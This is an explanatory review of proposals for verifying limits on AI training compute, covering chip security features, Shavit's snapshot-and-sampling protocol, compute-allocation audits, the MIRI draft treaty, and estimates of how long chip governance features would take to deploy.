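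AI accelerators have a shorter record, and their makers designed the protection for a different purpose, which is to let a customer use a rented chip without exposing data to the cloud company. RAND researchers whom Ansari quotes wrote that the H100's security features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack". O'Gara and colleagues similarly say that current TEEs in general don't address an untrusted operator who has sole access to the hardware and isn't inspected.

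It is less clear whether TEEs can protect jobs that run across several AI chips. The H100 has dedicated hardware to encrypt the link between one chip and the rest of its server. According to O'Gara and colleagues, protecting a job that runs across several chips would probably also require encryption hardware on the fast links between them. Ansari stated in April that TEEs on AI chips did not yet cover such jobs, relying on a 2024 report. That report also said NVIDIA had suggested that its next generation would support them, so it is good evidence about the H100 as it was in 2024 but weak evidence about newer chips.

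Protecting every chip would still leave the verifier with thousands of separate reports. O'Gara and colleagues note that one chip's report may not show whether the whole cluster broke a rule, so researchers also need a way to combine the reports and confirm that none is missing.

For models in use, the main gap is in what customers can check. In September, Ansari found that cloud companies already offered protected AI chips as infrastructure, but that customers could not get attestation through the interfaces they use to send requests to a model. Ansari rated the mechanism near-term.

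### Whether a worst-case adversary makes everything infeasible

Scher and Thiergart assume the adversary is the best-equipped kind of state, the most capable of the attacker classes behind RAND's security levels, and give it physical access to the chips. They aim to make a violation several orders of magnitude harder, for example by making a forbidden training run take more than 100 times as long. At 100 times its original length, the 29-day run would take almost eight years. They don't require the mechanism to be unbreakable, a standard that almost nothing in this field would meet against such an adversary.

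Baker and colleagues note that weaker measures can be useful in combination. If a violation had to get past three checks, each with an even chance of catching it, it would escape one time in eight, provided the checks were independent. Two checks that rely on the same chip key will both fail if someone extracts it, whereas a whistleblower program doesn't depend on the key. Baker and colleagues therefore combine chip features with separate devices and with evidence from people, including interviews and whistleblowing.

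An added cost deters some evaders more than others. If extracting a key cost $10,000 per chip, a reseller with 50 chips would need $500,000 and a laboratory willing to do the work, which might well end the business. A state hiding 10,000 chips would pay $100 million, a small part of the billions that Scher and Thiergart imagine it spending. The state would have to pay again when it replaced its chips, which O'Gara and colleagues assume happens every two or three years. It might also have to find a new attack if the manufacturer had fixed the old flaw. And it would need technicians to open thousands of chips in secret, any one of whom might talk to an inspector.

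## Protocol designs for accounting for computing power

Even if every chip's reports were accurate, a verifier would still have to work out what thousands of chips had been doing for months, without seeing the developer's code or model. Some researchers argue that this is feasible. They design a complete procedure and then search it for gaps, which they can do before anyone builds the hardware, but their conclusions depend on how thorough the search is.

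### Weight snapshots and training transcripts

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) set out the design that started this line of work. (Chinchilla is a language model DeepMind announced in 2022.) Shavit assumes that a developer will break a training rule only if it can still appear to comply, and that it may have help from a government's hackers.

During training, each chip holds part of the model's weights in its memory. At random moments, the firmware pauses the chip, copies those weights to the owner's storage and computes a hash, a short fingerprint that in practice no other data would match. The chip keeps the hash, or signs it and sends it to a server the verifier trusts. The timing has to be random because a developer who knew the schedule could load fake weights just before each snapshot.

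The developer also keeps a training transcript, which contains the settings, the training data and intermediate copies of the weights. Training with the same settings and data leads to nearly the same weights, so rerunning an accurate transcript should reproduce the snapshot. The developer has to produce a transcript to account for each hash that inspectors find on a chip. Inspectors can therefore catch a developer whose transcript shows a forbidden run or who fails to produce a transcript.

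Inspectors visit a random sample of chips, or have the servers sent to a neutral site. They check each chip's serial number, read its hashes and look for signs of tampering. Governments would also have to track chips from the factory, since inspectors can only sample chips they know about.

### How many chips to inspect

Inspectors can sample chips for undeclared work as they would sample enclosures for tampering. If 1 percent of a country's chips hold such work, each random check has a 99 percent chance of missing it, so 300 checks have about a 95 percent chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of finding at least one such chip. This probability does not depend on the total number of chips, so 300 checks work as well for a million chips as for 50,000.

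The calculation assumes that the register lists every chip, that the owner cannot influence which chips inspectors pick, and that checking a chip used in a violation always reveals the violation. The chance of success would fall to 78 percent if a check worked only half the time, and to zero if the chips used in the violation were missing from the register.

It also assumes that the share of chips used to cheat stays at 1 percent as the fleet grows. This is the weakest assumption, because a cheat needs a certain amount of compute, however many chips the country has. By Shavit's figures, a run of about 10²⁵ FLOP would occupy 314 H100s for a year at full speed. The table shows how many chips inspectors would have to check to have a 90 percent chance of catching such a run.

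| Chips the owner has | Share the run needs | Checks per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 31% | 7 |
| 100,000 | 0.31% | 771 |
| 10 million | 0.0031% | 77,200 |

Shavit assumes that each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, so about 95 percent of the chips used to break the rules will have saved one after 30 days. For the fleet of 100,000, this reduces the share of chips that hold evidence against the owner from 0.314 to 0.298 percent. A random sample of 771 chips then has a 90 percent chance of including at least one of them (1 − (1 − 0.00298)⁷⁷¹). Running more slowly on fewer chips hardly helps the owner avoid detection, because inspectors then get more chances to sample each chip.

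Shavit also estimated how many inspectors it would take to look for such runs worldwide. With ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, inspectors would make about 232,000 checks a year. At 1,000 checks per inspector, that would take 232 people, fewer than the 280 active inspectors the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. But the number of checks rises in proportion to the world's total compute, and also as better algorithms reduce the size of the runs that matter. If those runs were a tenth of the size, the same calculation would give about 2,300 inspectors.

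Shavit's protocol guarantees detection only for training runs that reach twice the compute limit, because a snapshot from early in a run doesn't prove a violation; the developer could have stopped before reaching the limit. To enforce a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP, a verifier therefore has to use half that figure in the calculation, which roughly doubles the number of checks.

More frequent snapshots would make each inspection more informative but would slow the training. At one snapshot per chip every ten days, a run on 10,000 chips would have 1,000 interruptions a day. If each lasted two seconds and held up all the other chips, the run would lose about 2 percent of its time. With 100,000 chips, it would lose nearly a quarter. Taking snapshots a tenth as often would reduce the loss, but only 26 percent of the chips involved in a violation would have a snapshot after 30 days, and inspectors would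 have to check almost four times as many chips.

AI chips also run climate models and other scientific work, and Shavit knew of no straightforward way for the firmware to recognize which jobs were AI training. Until someone finds one, some chips have to be exempt, however many inspectors there are, and the guarantee covers only those the owner submits to monitoring.

### What became of proof of training

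Checking the transcript was the step Shavit left most open. Repeating the whole training run would take as much compute as the original, and few developers would hand over their data and weights. Shavit hoped to adapt proof-of-learning, a 2021 method for showing that someone did the training they claim. The adapted version would have to catch a developer who invents a harmless training history for a forbidden model. Shavit thought it "plausible" that faking a transcript would be very difficult and that tests could detect fakes. This is a reasonable conjecture, but Shavit did not prove it.

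Cryptographers could in principle extend zero-knowledge proofs from a model's answers to its training. In 2023, Shavit considered such methods too inefficient for the largest models, and in April 2026 Ansari rated them "requires R&D". Part of the difficulty is that most of these proofs use exact arithmetic on whole numbers, while AI training uses rounded decimals, so the proof has to reproduce every rounding step.

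*Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) describes growing interest in starting with inference verification, which checks that monitored chips only run permitted models, for example by recomputing a sample of their outputs. Lui considers training verification arguably more demanding, but warns against putting most of the field's effort into inference. Inference verification alone could support a complete pause on training, but a treaty that allowed training up to some limit would still need something like Shavit's transcripts.

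### Metering on the chip

On-chip metering would be simpler, since it needs no transcripts. The H100 already has counters that track operations, memory accesses, traffic between chips and power use, and designers could add logic that compares a count with a maximum set in a license. Ansari considers on-chip metering the cheapest approach but the weakest against a hostile owner, because firmware can access the counters. It could suit domestic regulation, where cloud companies mostly cooperate.

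In the FlexHEG proposal (Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees), a security processor called the guarantee processor shares the AI chip's enclosure and would also measure how much computing the chip does. It monitors every instruction and data transfer into or out of the chip, so it can keep its own total without relying on the chip's counters and avoid counting the same work twice. Ansari thinks one enclosure is easier to protect than thousands of security blocks scattered across a chip, but an attacker who gets into it defeats the whole mechanism. Nobody has published an estimate of how much the chip would slow down if all its traffic passed through a second processor.

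Even a perfect meter would measure only the total amount of computation. Ten thousand chips can perform 10²⁵ operations in a month whether they are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. A brief from the UN (2025) lists both the amount and the allocation of compute among the things that verifiers can check now or in the near future, but the allocation is harder to check. Verifiers can check the amount by counting chips, but to check the allocation they have to find out what each job was for. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* also expresses doubt that checking only aggregates would be enough, such as a model's total training FLOP or the fraction of compute that goes to training.

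### Dean and Larsen's compute disclosures

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, November 2026) proposed using company records and auditors to account for how AI companies allocate their compute. Dean and Larsen want these companies to slow down by moving compute from making models more capable to other uses, which requires a way to confirm that a company has done so. A week earlier, their colleague Lifland (2026) had explained in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that auditors would have to confirm that the compute they can see follows the claimed allocation and rule out hidden compute elsewhere.

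The procedure starts with a log of every job the company runs. Each entry records the chip-hours, the type of chip, the time and who ran the job. For research, it also includes the code and datasets. For a model in use, it also records which model ran, how many tokens it processed and whether the results feed back into training. Because AI agents now start jobs themselves, research entries also link each job to the agent that launched it and to any further jobs it launched.

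The company then converts the chip-hours into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents. The conversion ratio can change the result considerably. Suppose a company uses 1,000 new chips for research and 2,000 H100s for customers. Research takes half of its compute if each new chip counts as two H100s, and 60 percent if each counts as three. Dean and Larsen therefore want companies to publish their conversion ratios.

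Next, people and AI classifiers divide the jobs into capabilities work and everything else. Dean and Larsen count a project as capabilities work if it makes models more capable at all, even if it also makes them safer. They concede that the boundary is hard to define precisely. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) identifies the related difficulty of making a counting rule hard to game without discouraging responsible risk management. If a safety project would use up part of a company's capabilities allowance, the company has a reason to drop it.

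The company publishes the result, perhaps every two weeks. In Dean and Larsen's illustrative example, 66 percent of compute goes to capabilities, 19 percent to serving customers, 4 percent to classifiers that check for misuse and 4 percent to other research, while 7 percent is idle. In their hypothetical example of a company that has slowed down, capabilities work falls to 20 percent and serving customers rises to 51 percent.

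Each report would also describe about 30 projects from outside the capabilities category, which the company would choose at random with probability proportional to their compute. If mislabeled projects used a tenth of the compute outside that category, a sample of 30 would have a 96 percent chance of including at least one, but if they used a hundredth, the chance would be only 26 percent. Readers would still have to recognize the project as mislabeled from the company's description.

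Finally, an outside auditor checks the report. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish it through a channel that penalizes false statements, first in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires and later in financial disclosures. They expect the threat of liability to make chief executives and boards check their own figures more carefully.

### The claim of a 6 percent error

Dean and Larsen judge this baseline too weak to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would put companies under pressure to cheat. A company could leave compute out of the log, use someone else's compute, or mislabel capabilities work. The last two especially worry them because neither requires an explicit lie. Staff who want to keep a project going may file it under a category that doesn't count. Executives could also deceive the auditor, or employees could deceive the executives.

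Dean and Larsen argue that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6 percent, even under this pressure. The figure is their judgment of how well a proposed audit would perform. It is not based on a trial, and they do not claim to have measured how often companies would fool auditors. When Larsen and Dean (2026) reposted *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* on the AI Futures Project's blog, they said they had published it quickly and were "not very confident in any given detail".

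Whether 6 percent is good enough depends on the rule. If the figure means 6 percent of all the company's compute, it hardly matters when capabilities work takes 66 percent. But under the 15 percent cap that Larsen and Dean also discuss, a company that reported 15 percent could be using 21 percent, two-fifths more than the cap allows.

A design on paper is better for revealing failures than for predicting success rates. Shavit saw without a prototype that exempt chips would escape the guarantee, and the sampling calculations hold for any hardware that meets their assumptions. But an error rate depends on how auditors and classifiers perform with real records, and on attacks the designers may not have thought of. The 6 percent figure is therefore best treated as a target for the audit to meet.

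Some of this would be fairly easy to test. A company could plant mislabeled jobs in its own log, without telling the auditors which ones, and count how many the auditors found. If they found all 50 planted jobs, the company could say with 95 percent confidence that they would miss no more than about 6 percent of similar jobs. The test would not cover compute that was never logged.

### Anthropic's allocation figures

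Anthropic has already published figures of roughly this kind. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) included compute allocation as one of three measures of AI development. Anthropic said it chose this measure because compute is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*).

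According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, about 6 percent of the compute that Anthropic used for AI research and development from July 13 to July 20, 2026 went to safety research. Counting only research and development done with AI, the share was about 12 percent. Anthropic calls these estimates conservative because they leave out projects that serve both safety and capabilities, as well as the compute for safety classifiers. It also points out that safety research often needs less compute than training leading models, so the share does not measure the company's whole safety effort.

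The disclosure shows that a large AI company can sort at least a week of its research compute into categories, but not that the company sorted it correctly. The week may also be unrepresentative if a large training run started or finished during it. IT之家 reports that Anthropic regards the measures as prototypes, and that common methods and independent verification are still unsolved problems for comparing laboratories. Anthropic plans to bring in outside evaluators, but in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative.

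The safety share would be difficult to audit even with full access. In Dean and Larsen's example of a company that has not slowed down, research outside capabilities takes 4 percent of all compute, or about 6 percent of the compute for research and development. An audit with a margin of error of 6 percent of total compute could not establish whether that research had taken place at all.

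## Scenario studies of verifying international limits on AI training

Several studies suppose that countries have agreed to limit AI, then examine how each could check that the others are complying. Nobody has tried such an arrangement, so the conclusions depend on assumptions about where chips are, what dangerous training requires and whom governments will let in to inspect.

### Trading access for technology

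In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart asked how the US and Chinese governments could each verify that the other was complying with an agreement on AI development. They assumed that states were closely involved in the leading AI projects, and that the will to cooperate was as strong worldwide as it was in the United States after the September 11 attacks. They examined three goals, which they chose to illustrate the available methods and did not necessarily recommend for a treaty.

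One goal is to locate AI chips. Scher and Thiergart rate physical inspections and an ownership register as highly feasible within a year, while chips that prove their location by timing signals would take two to four years. Adding a security processor like FlexHEG's to existing chips would take one to two years of development and about another year to manufacture and fit the processors. Technicians would still have to find and reach each chip once.

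Scher and Thiergart would mainly track chips from the factory rather than search for secret data centers. Fewer than 20 plants fabricate the most advanced AI chips, while the world has tens of thousands of data centers. Advances in distributed training could also let several small sites work together as one large site.

Another goal is to show that known chips are not being used for a large training run. One way to check is to rerun a sample of declared jobs in a data center that both governments trust. This would require handing over code and model weights, which Scher and Thiergart think a government might guard as closely as the location of its nuclear weapons.

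They therefore favor limiting the connections between small groups of chips, which needs no access to code. The chips could still answer customers in text, which requires much less traffic than training. Each group might have 128 chips, and cameras would confirm that nobody had changed the cables. The approach uses existing networking equipment, but it could also block permitted services that handle images or video. A new training method that needs less traffic could also make the limit ineffective.

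Power monitoring is easier to evade. An operator might disguise training as inference by running it 20 percent slower, a delay a state could easily tolerate. Scher and Thiergart suggest letting an inspector read the code once while recording the chips' power use, then comparing later readings with that baseline.

The remaining goal is to confirm the results of a model evaluation. Even if a trusted execution environment confirms which model was tested, the test still has to measure how dangerous that model is. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) contrasts this problem with inspections under the treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles, where inspectors measured neutrons to distinguish a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same. There is no comparable way to measure whether an AI system will cause harm. This is a serious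 objection to relying on evaluations, but it matters less for counting chips or limiting the traffic between them.

Scher and Thiergart argue that access can often substitute for missing technology. This is most convincing for locating chips, which a person can count today, and least convincing for evaluations, where access could mean showing a rival the model itself. They find that most verification methods need years of research, but still call verification "likely feasible, even if it is needed very soon" because access could make up for the missing methods. Until those methods are ready, governments would have to admit inspectors to do the checking.

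### Six layers of verification

In July 2025, Baker and colleagues designed a system with more redundancy. They consider only activities that use thousands of AI chips for several months. For these, they propose six "layers", each of which should be able to detect every kind of violation: false declarations, declared work that breaks the rules, undeclared work at known sites, and hidden sites.

| Layer | How it would reveal a violation | What it still needs |
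|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips sign records of what they ran | Secure designs that outsiders have vetted and chipmakers have adopted |
| Network taps | Devices sample the data passing between chips | Suitable taps and a way to match the data to declared jobs |
| Analog sensors | Power and other readings show whether declared jobs explain all the computing | Better models of each job's power use and tests for faked records |
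| Whistleblower programs | Staff report violations | Protection for staff and regular contact with verifiers |
| Interviews | Staff reveal violations or contradict one another | Access to staff and agreed limits on questions |
| National intelligence | Agencies use spies, intercepted signals and hacking | Enough reach inside the other country |

Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the three technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. The strongest network taps would require changes to proprietary hardware beside or inside the AI chip's package. Analog sensors are simpler, but putting one on every chip would take millions of sensors, and using one per server rack would give less precise results.

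The personnel layers could start sooner. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for Gemini, so a secret project of that size would have many potential informants. But a government could use a small, carefully vetted team, and automation may reduce the number of people it needs. Baker and colleagues list no open research problems for these layers, but that is partly because their work was unclassified, and it does not show that the layers are ready.

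Baker and colleagues propose starting with initial development and pilot programs, perhaps through voluntary commitments by companies. Leading security experts or intelligence agencies would then try to defeat the results (red-teaming). Manufacturing and widespread adoption would come last. This order reserves scarce expert attention and factory capacity for designs that have survived the earlier stages. They put no dates on the sequence and report that most of the specific problems were receiving little or no work in early 2025.

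### The MIRI draft treaty

In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI published a full draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Superintelligence here means AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition to prevent its development, possibly for decades.

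The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. It would also ban further training of existing models that uses more than 10²³ FLOP. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would have to submit its code and data, use only approved methods, and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs would need no approval.

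Anyone with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the chips in a declared facility. Countries would update their registers at least every 90 days, give 14 days' notice before moving chips, and destroy broken ones under supervision. Verifiers would monitor the chips continuously, using inspectors, cameras, power measurements and reruns of declared jobs. If they could not determine what a chip was doing, its owner would have to switch it off. The coalition would also monitor chip factories and restrict research into more efficient training.

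The limit of 16 chips follows from the training limits. At the speeds MIRI assumes, 16 H100s would take a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Larger clusters are much faster, so they would be registered first under MIRI's timetable.

| H100s in the cluster | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Deadline for registration |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
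| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

The timetable has a gap between the cluster sizes it lists. A cluster of 900 chips would not have to be registered until day 100, but it could complete a banned training run in 13 days, which is enough time for seven such runs before registration. The timetable also conflicts with the treaty text, which gives countries 120 days to consolidate every cluster above the 16-chip limit.

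By MIRI's figures, one of the 128-chip groups in Scher and Thiergart's example could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about three months without exchanging data with the others. Slow connections between groups of that size could help enforce a limit of 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP, but MIRI's limit would require smaller groups or additional checks.

MIRI describes its numbers as best guesses. Scher and colleagues believe the agreement would have been technically sufficient to prevent superintelligence if governments had adopted it at the time of writing, but concede that the political will did not exist.

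These scenarios rely to varying degrees on five assumptions: verifiers can count most AI chips, states cannot hide large sites, dangerous training needs a lot of compute, governments will admit inspectors, and separate layers of verification fail independently.

### Can verifiers count most chips?

Existing chips are harder to count than new ones. MIRI estimates that smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and one million H100s into China. Sales records would show where those chips were first sold but not necessarily where they are now.

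Counting most chips may not be enough, because the danger depends on how many are missing. If the world had the equivalent of ten million H100s and verifiers found 99 percent of them, 100,000 would be missing. If these were split among 100 secret sites, each would have 1,000 chips, enough to reach MIRI's limit in 12 days.

A government can look for smuggled chips by questioning dealers, searching buildings and paying owners to come forward, but if it wants to cheat, it can keep the chips it finds. The assumption is therefore reasonable for private owners but much weaker for a state planning a secret project.

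### Can states hide large sites?

Scher and Thiergart doubt that verification could depend on finding secret data centers, except perhaps those with more than 50,000 AI chips. A more optimistic estimate in the MIRI draft is that intelligence services could probably find sites with around 10,000 H100s, but that finding sites with 1,000 is uncertain and finding those with fewer than 100 could be quite difficult. Neither estimate comes from a test in which one team hid a site and another looked for it.

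Even on the optimistic estimate, the smallest site that intelligence services could probably find is more than 600 times the size of the largest cluster the treaty would leave unmonitored. Finding large sites would still limit the scale of hidden training runs, because a hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s could break the 10²⁴ limit in 12 days but would need more than three years to reach 10²⁶.

### Does dangerous training need a lot of compute?

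If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the rate MIRI uses, a training run that once needed 10²⁴ FLOP would need about a ninth as much after two years. A cluster of 16 H100s could then finish it in 81 days instead of two years. The treaty's members could lower its limits, but the treaty would eventually have to cover consumer computers, which MIRI considers undesirable and perhaps impossible.

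This is why the draft restricts research as well as chips. MIRI estimates that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, few enough for governments to interview many of them and track where they work. But MIRI acknowledges that a few people with ordinary computers could work on a different approach to AI. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) explores more detailed ways to check such a ban and warns that research on verification could guide people trying to evade it.

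The draft also allows people to keep using existing models, because in August 2025 they did not obviously seem capable of substantially advancing superintelligence research. That reasoning is weaker now that Anthropic reports that its model Claude leads about a quarter of the company's internal AI research and development. If permitted models can do forbidden research, verifiers will have to monitor what people use them for, which MIRI expects to be harder than detecting new training.

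### Will governments admit inspectors?

The MIRI draft gives inspectors continuous access to declared sites. It also allows up to 20 "challenge inspections" a year in each country at suspected secret sites. The host would have to open the site within 24 hours, and in the meantime other countries could watch it and search departing vehicles. This monitoring could stop the owner from removing thousands of chips, but the delay would leave time to erase records.

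The larger problem is that every challenge inspection needs the consent of the treaty's executive council, which initially consists of the United States and China, so either country could veto an inspection of its own territory. The other could still use its intelligence services and, if it had credible evidence, respond with sanctions or, as a last resort, military force. A veto would be risky for the country that used it, but would not show whether a violation had occurred. The draft also allows less physical access to sensitive facilities, and a military site is an obvious place for a secret project.

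A government can also withdraw its consent. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) calls the 1991 START nuclear treaty perhaps the closest precedent for such an agreement. START allowed a country to leave on six months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests. Russia suspended its participation in a successor treaty, New START. At the speeds MIRI assumes, a country with 100,000 H100s could perform 10²⁶ operations in 12 days. Six months' notice would therefore protect the other side only if inspectors could keep those chips under control until the notice expired.

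### Do the layers fail independently?

If three verification layers each miss 30 percent of violations and fail independently, together they will miss 2.7 percent (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). If one cause defeats all three, they could miss as many as 30 percent, no better than a single layer.

Even a rare common cause of missed violations can greatly raise the combined miss rate. Suppose that every layer misses the best-concealed 5 percent of violations. If each layer's overall miss rate is still 30 percent, it misses 26.3 percent of the other violations. Three layers together would then miss 6.7 percent of all violations (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.263³). Six layers would still miss about 5 percent, whereas six fully independent layers would miss less than 0.1 percent.

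Some of the six layers that Baker and colleagues call "largely independent" share weaknesses. A small, loyal team would make whistleblower programs, interviews and spying all less effective. The technical layers depend on someone first finding the chips, since an undeclared site will have no taps or sensors.

The layers can also reinforce one another. To defeat a chip's security, a state may need engineers to find a flaw or alter the design. One expert interviewed by Baker and colleagues said that many people at a chip manufacturer would normally know about a design change. Tampering would then give the personnel layers more chances to detect a violation, and the combined miss rate could fall below 2.7 percent. Without trials, nobody can say which effect is larger, so the figure that assumes independence is not a safe estimate of the miss rate for six layers.

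### The US-China talks of autumn 2026

Talks between the United States and China, the two countries that matter most in these scenarios, have produced much less than the studies suppose. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI guardrails earlier in 2026 but signed nothing, according to Stan (2026) in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*. The two governments held their first AI dialogue in September, Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*.

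The Washington summit on September 25 ended without a binding agreement on AI. According to Mills (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*, the only concrete outcome was an agreement to continue the dialogue and discuss a way to notify each other of incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported that the leaders had agreed to create a channel. Such a channel would mainly carry what each government chose to report, but a verifier needs evidence that doesn't depend on the other side's honesty.

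On November 19, the presidents met again in Shenzhen and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). They discussed superintelligence but did not specifically define it. Neither government has announced chip counts, inspections or any other way to check the other's compliance. MIRI's plan for phasing in its treaty starts with confidence-building and voluntary disclosure, and the two countries would test methods for verifying chip use only at the third of six stages.

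## Estimates of cost and lead time for governance features in chips

If the United States and China agreed to verify AI work through the chips themselves, someone would first have to build the necessary features. Estimates of how long that would take range from three months to twelve years, mainly because they cover different stages of the work and assume different attackers.

### The stages of lead time

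The first stage is specification, which means deciding what the feature must do and which attackers it must stop. *Secure, Governable Chips*, the CNAS study, recommends that NIST, the US standards agency, lead a working group on this, and that the Commerce Department base its requirements on the attackers it expects in each export market. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, a forecasting essay from around the start of 2026, allows about a year for governments to draft a policy and communicate it to chip companies.

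Engineers then design the feature into a chip, and they usually have to follow a product cycle. The essay puts the gap between NVIDIA's data-center chip generations at one to two years, so a feature that narrowly misses one generation could be delayed by up to two years, even if the engineering takes only a few months.

Manufacture and security testing come next. CNAS wants outside specialists to attack the chips, and governments to rely on the chips in more hostile settings only as they pass these tests. Testing can also lengthen the earlier stages, since fixing a flaw in the circuits may have to wait for the next generation of chips. The last stage is replacing chips that lack the feature, which stay in use long after the first chips with it go on sale.

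Adding a governance feature through a firmware update does not require designing or manufacturing new chips. It also does not require replacing chips already in use, provided they have the hardware security to run the update. The update must still be specified, tested and installed on each chip.

In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, Petrie (2024) roughly estimated that a chip company could develop a firmware-only proof of concept of a licensing system in three months and a more robust version in six. Under this design, a chip works only while it keeps receiving licenses from a regulator, so a stolen chip would soon stop working. Petrie compared this to the restriction on cryptocurrency mining that NVIDIA added to some of its chips in 2021. A license check is probably simpler, because it doesn't have to distinguish one kind of work from another. Any such estimate is difficult,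 however, because the necessary details of AI chips are not public.

Governance features that are deployed sooner are less secure, since an attacker with physical access may need to defeat only one check. CNAS proposed early firmware licensing as an additional precaution for exports already planned to places with a high risk of smuggling.

The difference between firmware and hardware affects what a law can demand. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version of the bill that a House committee passed in March 2026. The bill would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require security mechanisms on exported chips, using techniques feasible on the day of enactment. Rehman thinks a year is far too long. A year would be enough for firmware on Petrie's estimate, but too short for a new chip on any of the estimates below.

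### The CNAS estimates

Ansari and the forecasting essay both take their development times from *Secure, Governable Chips*, a January 2024 CNAS report by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers. The report estimated that leading chip firms could achieve adequate hardware security with "as little as 18 months" of involved technical effort, or up to four years. Ansari also cites its estimate that the chips would take a further four years to come into sufficiently wide use. If deployment starts only when development ends, the total is five and a half to eight years.

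The study also gives separate times for minimal and ideal versions, and readers disagree about how these relate to the headline range. Ansari treats 18 months to four years as the time for full implementation. According to the essay, the study gives four to eight years for developing fully tamper-proof chips. The shorter range may describe a minimal version and the longer one an ideal version, but CNAS's own summary mentions tamper-proofing in connection with the shorter range. Until this is resolved, a government that needs protection against states should plan on the longer range.

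The estimate is based on a judgment about how much work remains. CNAS says that chips from AMD, Apple, Intel and NVIDIA already have many of the necessary functions, and thinks firms could probably add the missing ones with moderate effort. It expects protection against physical tampering to be the main difficulty. The summary does not derive the estimate from separate stages or from the length of earlier chip projects, and according to the essay, the study gives no cost estimates.

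CNAS has not updated the figures in its later work. Its *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (December 2024) lists the security features that still need hardening but gives no new timeline.

The essay subtracts about a year from the development time for an ideal version to reflect progress since 2024, an adjustment it calls quite uncertain. That leaves three to seven years of development. Replacing the chips at major data centers would take another three to five, for a total of six to twelve years from early 2026. Even the one-year reduction may be generous, since the essay reports that work on the FlexHEG security processor had attracted about $4 million in late 2024 but had since stalled.

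Counted from the study's publication, CNAS's estimate of 18 months would have ended in July 2025. That doesn't refute the estimate, because it appears to assume that chip companies would lead the work, and by early 2026 they had not led the efforts on tamper-evident or tamper-proof hardware. The 18 months therefore start when a leading firm commits its engineers, so a government can't subtract the time since publication.

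Scher and Thiergart are more optimistic. They estimate two to five years for new chips with stronger security, including the time for those chips to make up most of the world's stock. The gap between their total and CNAS's depends largely on how quickly new chips replace old ones.

### How quickly new chips outnumber old ones

If every new chip has a feature from today, nobody retires an old chip, and the world's installed AI compute grows by a factor *g* each year, then the share of compute with the feature after *n* years is 1 − 1/*gⁿ*. The total is then *gⁿ* times today's, while the old chips, which lack the feature, still supply today's amount.

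| Annual growth in installed compute | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 33% | 56% | 80% |
| 2.5 times | 60% | 84% | 97% |
| 3.3 times | 70% | 91% | 99% |

The highest growth rate in the table is an estimate by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI chips, for the world's total stock since 2022. Growth now appears to be slower. Juniewicz and You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026), found that the compute sold each quarter had grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, compared with roughly six in 2023, by Epoch AI's figures. The formula uses growth in the stock rather than in sales, but if sales keep growing at a steady rate, the stock eventually grows at the same rate, so 2.5 is a reasonable value to use.

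At that rate, new chips would supply 90 percent of compute after two and a half years. If compute grew by a factor of 1.5 a year, this would take nearly six years. The four-year figure that Ansari cites from CNAS would be about right for 90 percent coverage if compute grew by a factor of 1.8 a year. It therefore looks conservative at current growth, but could still prove right if shortages of power or money slow the construction of data centers.

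The assumption that every new chip has the feature is optimistic. CNAS argues that a few allied countries could achieve this because they control the supply chain for the most advanced chips. If a tenth of new compute came from manufacturers outside the arrangement, coverage after two years would be 76 percent instead of 84 percent, and it could never exceed 90 percent.

Growth also doesn't remove the old chips. The world had more than 15 million H100-equivalents by January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Even if every chip sold since then had carried a governance feature, those 15 million would still lack it. The largest training run that Epoch AI knew of in mid-2026, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At the rate of useful work assumed earlier, 1 percent of the old chips could repeat that run in about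 96 days. Those 150,000 H100-equivalents would have to be in one place or spread across linked sites, but the largest known data center already has about 700,000.

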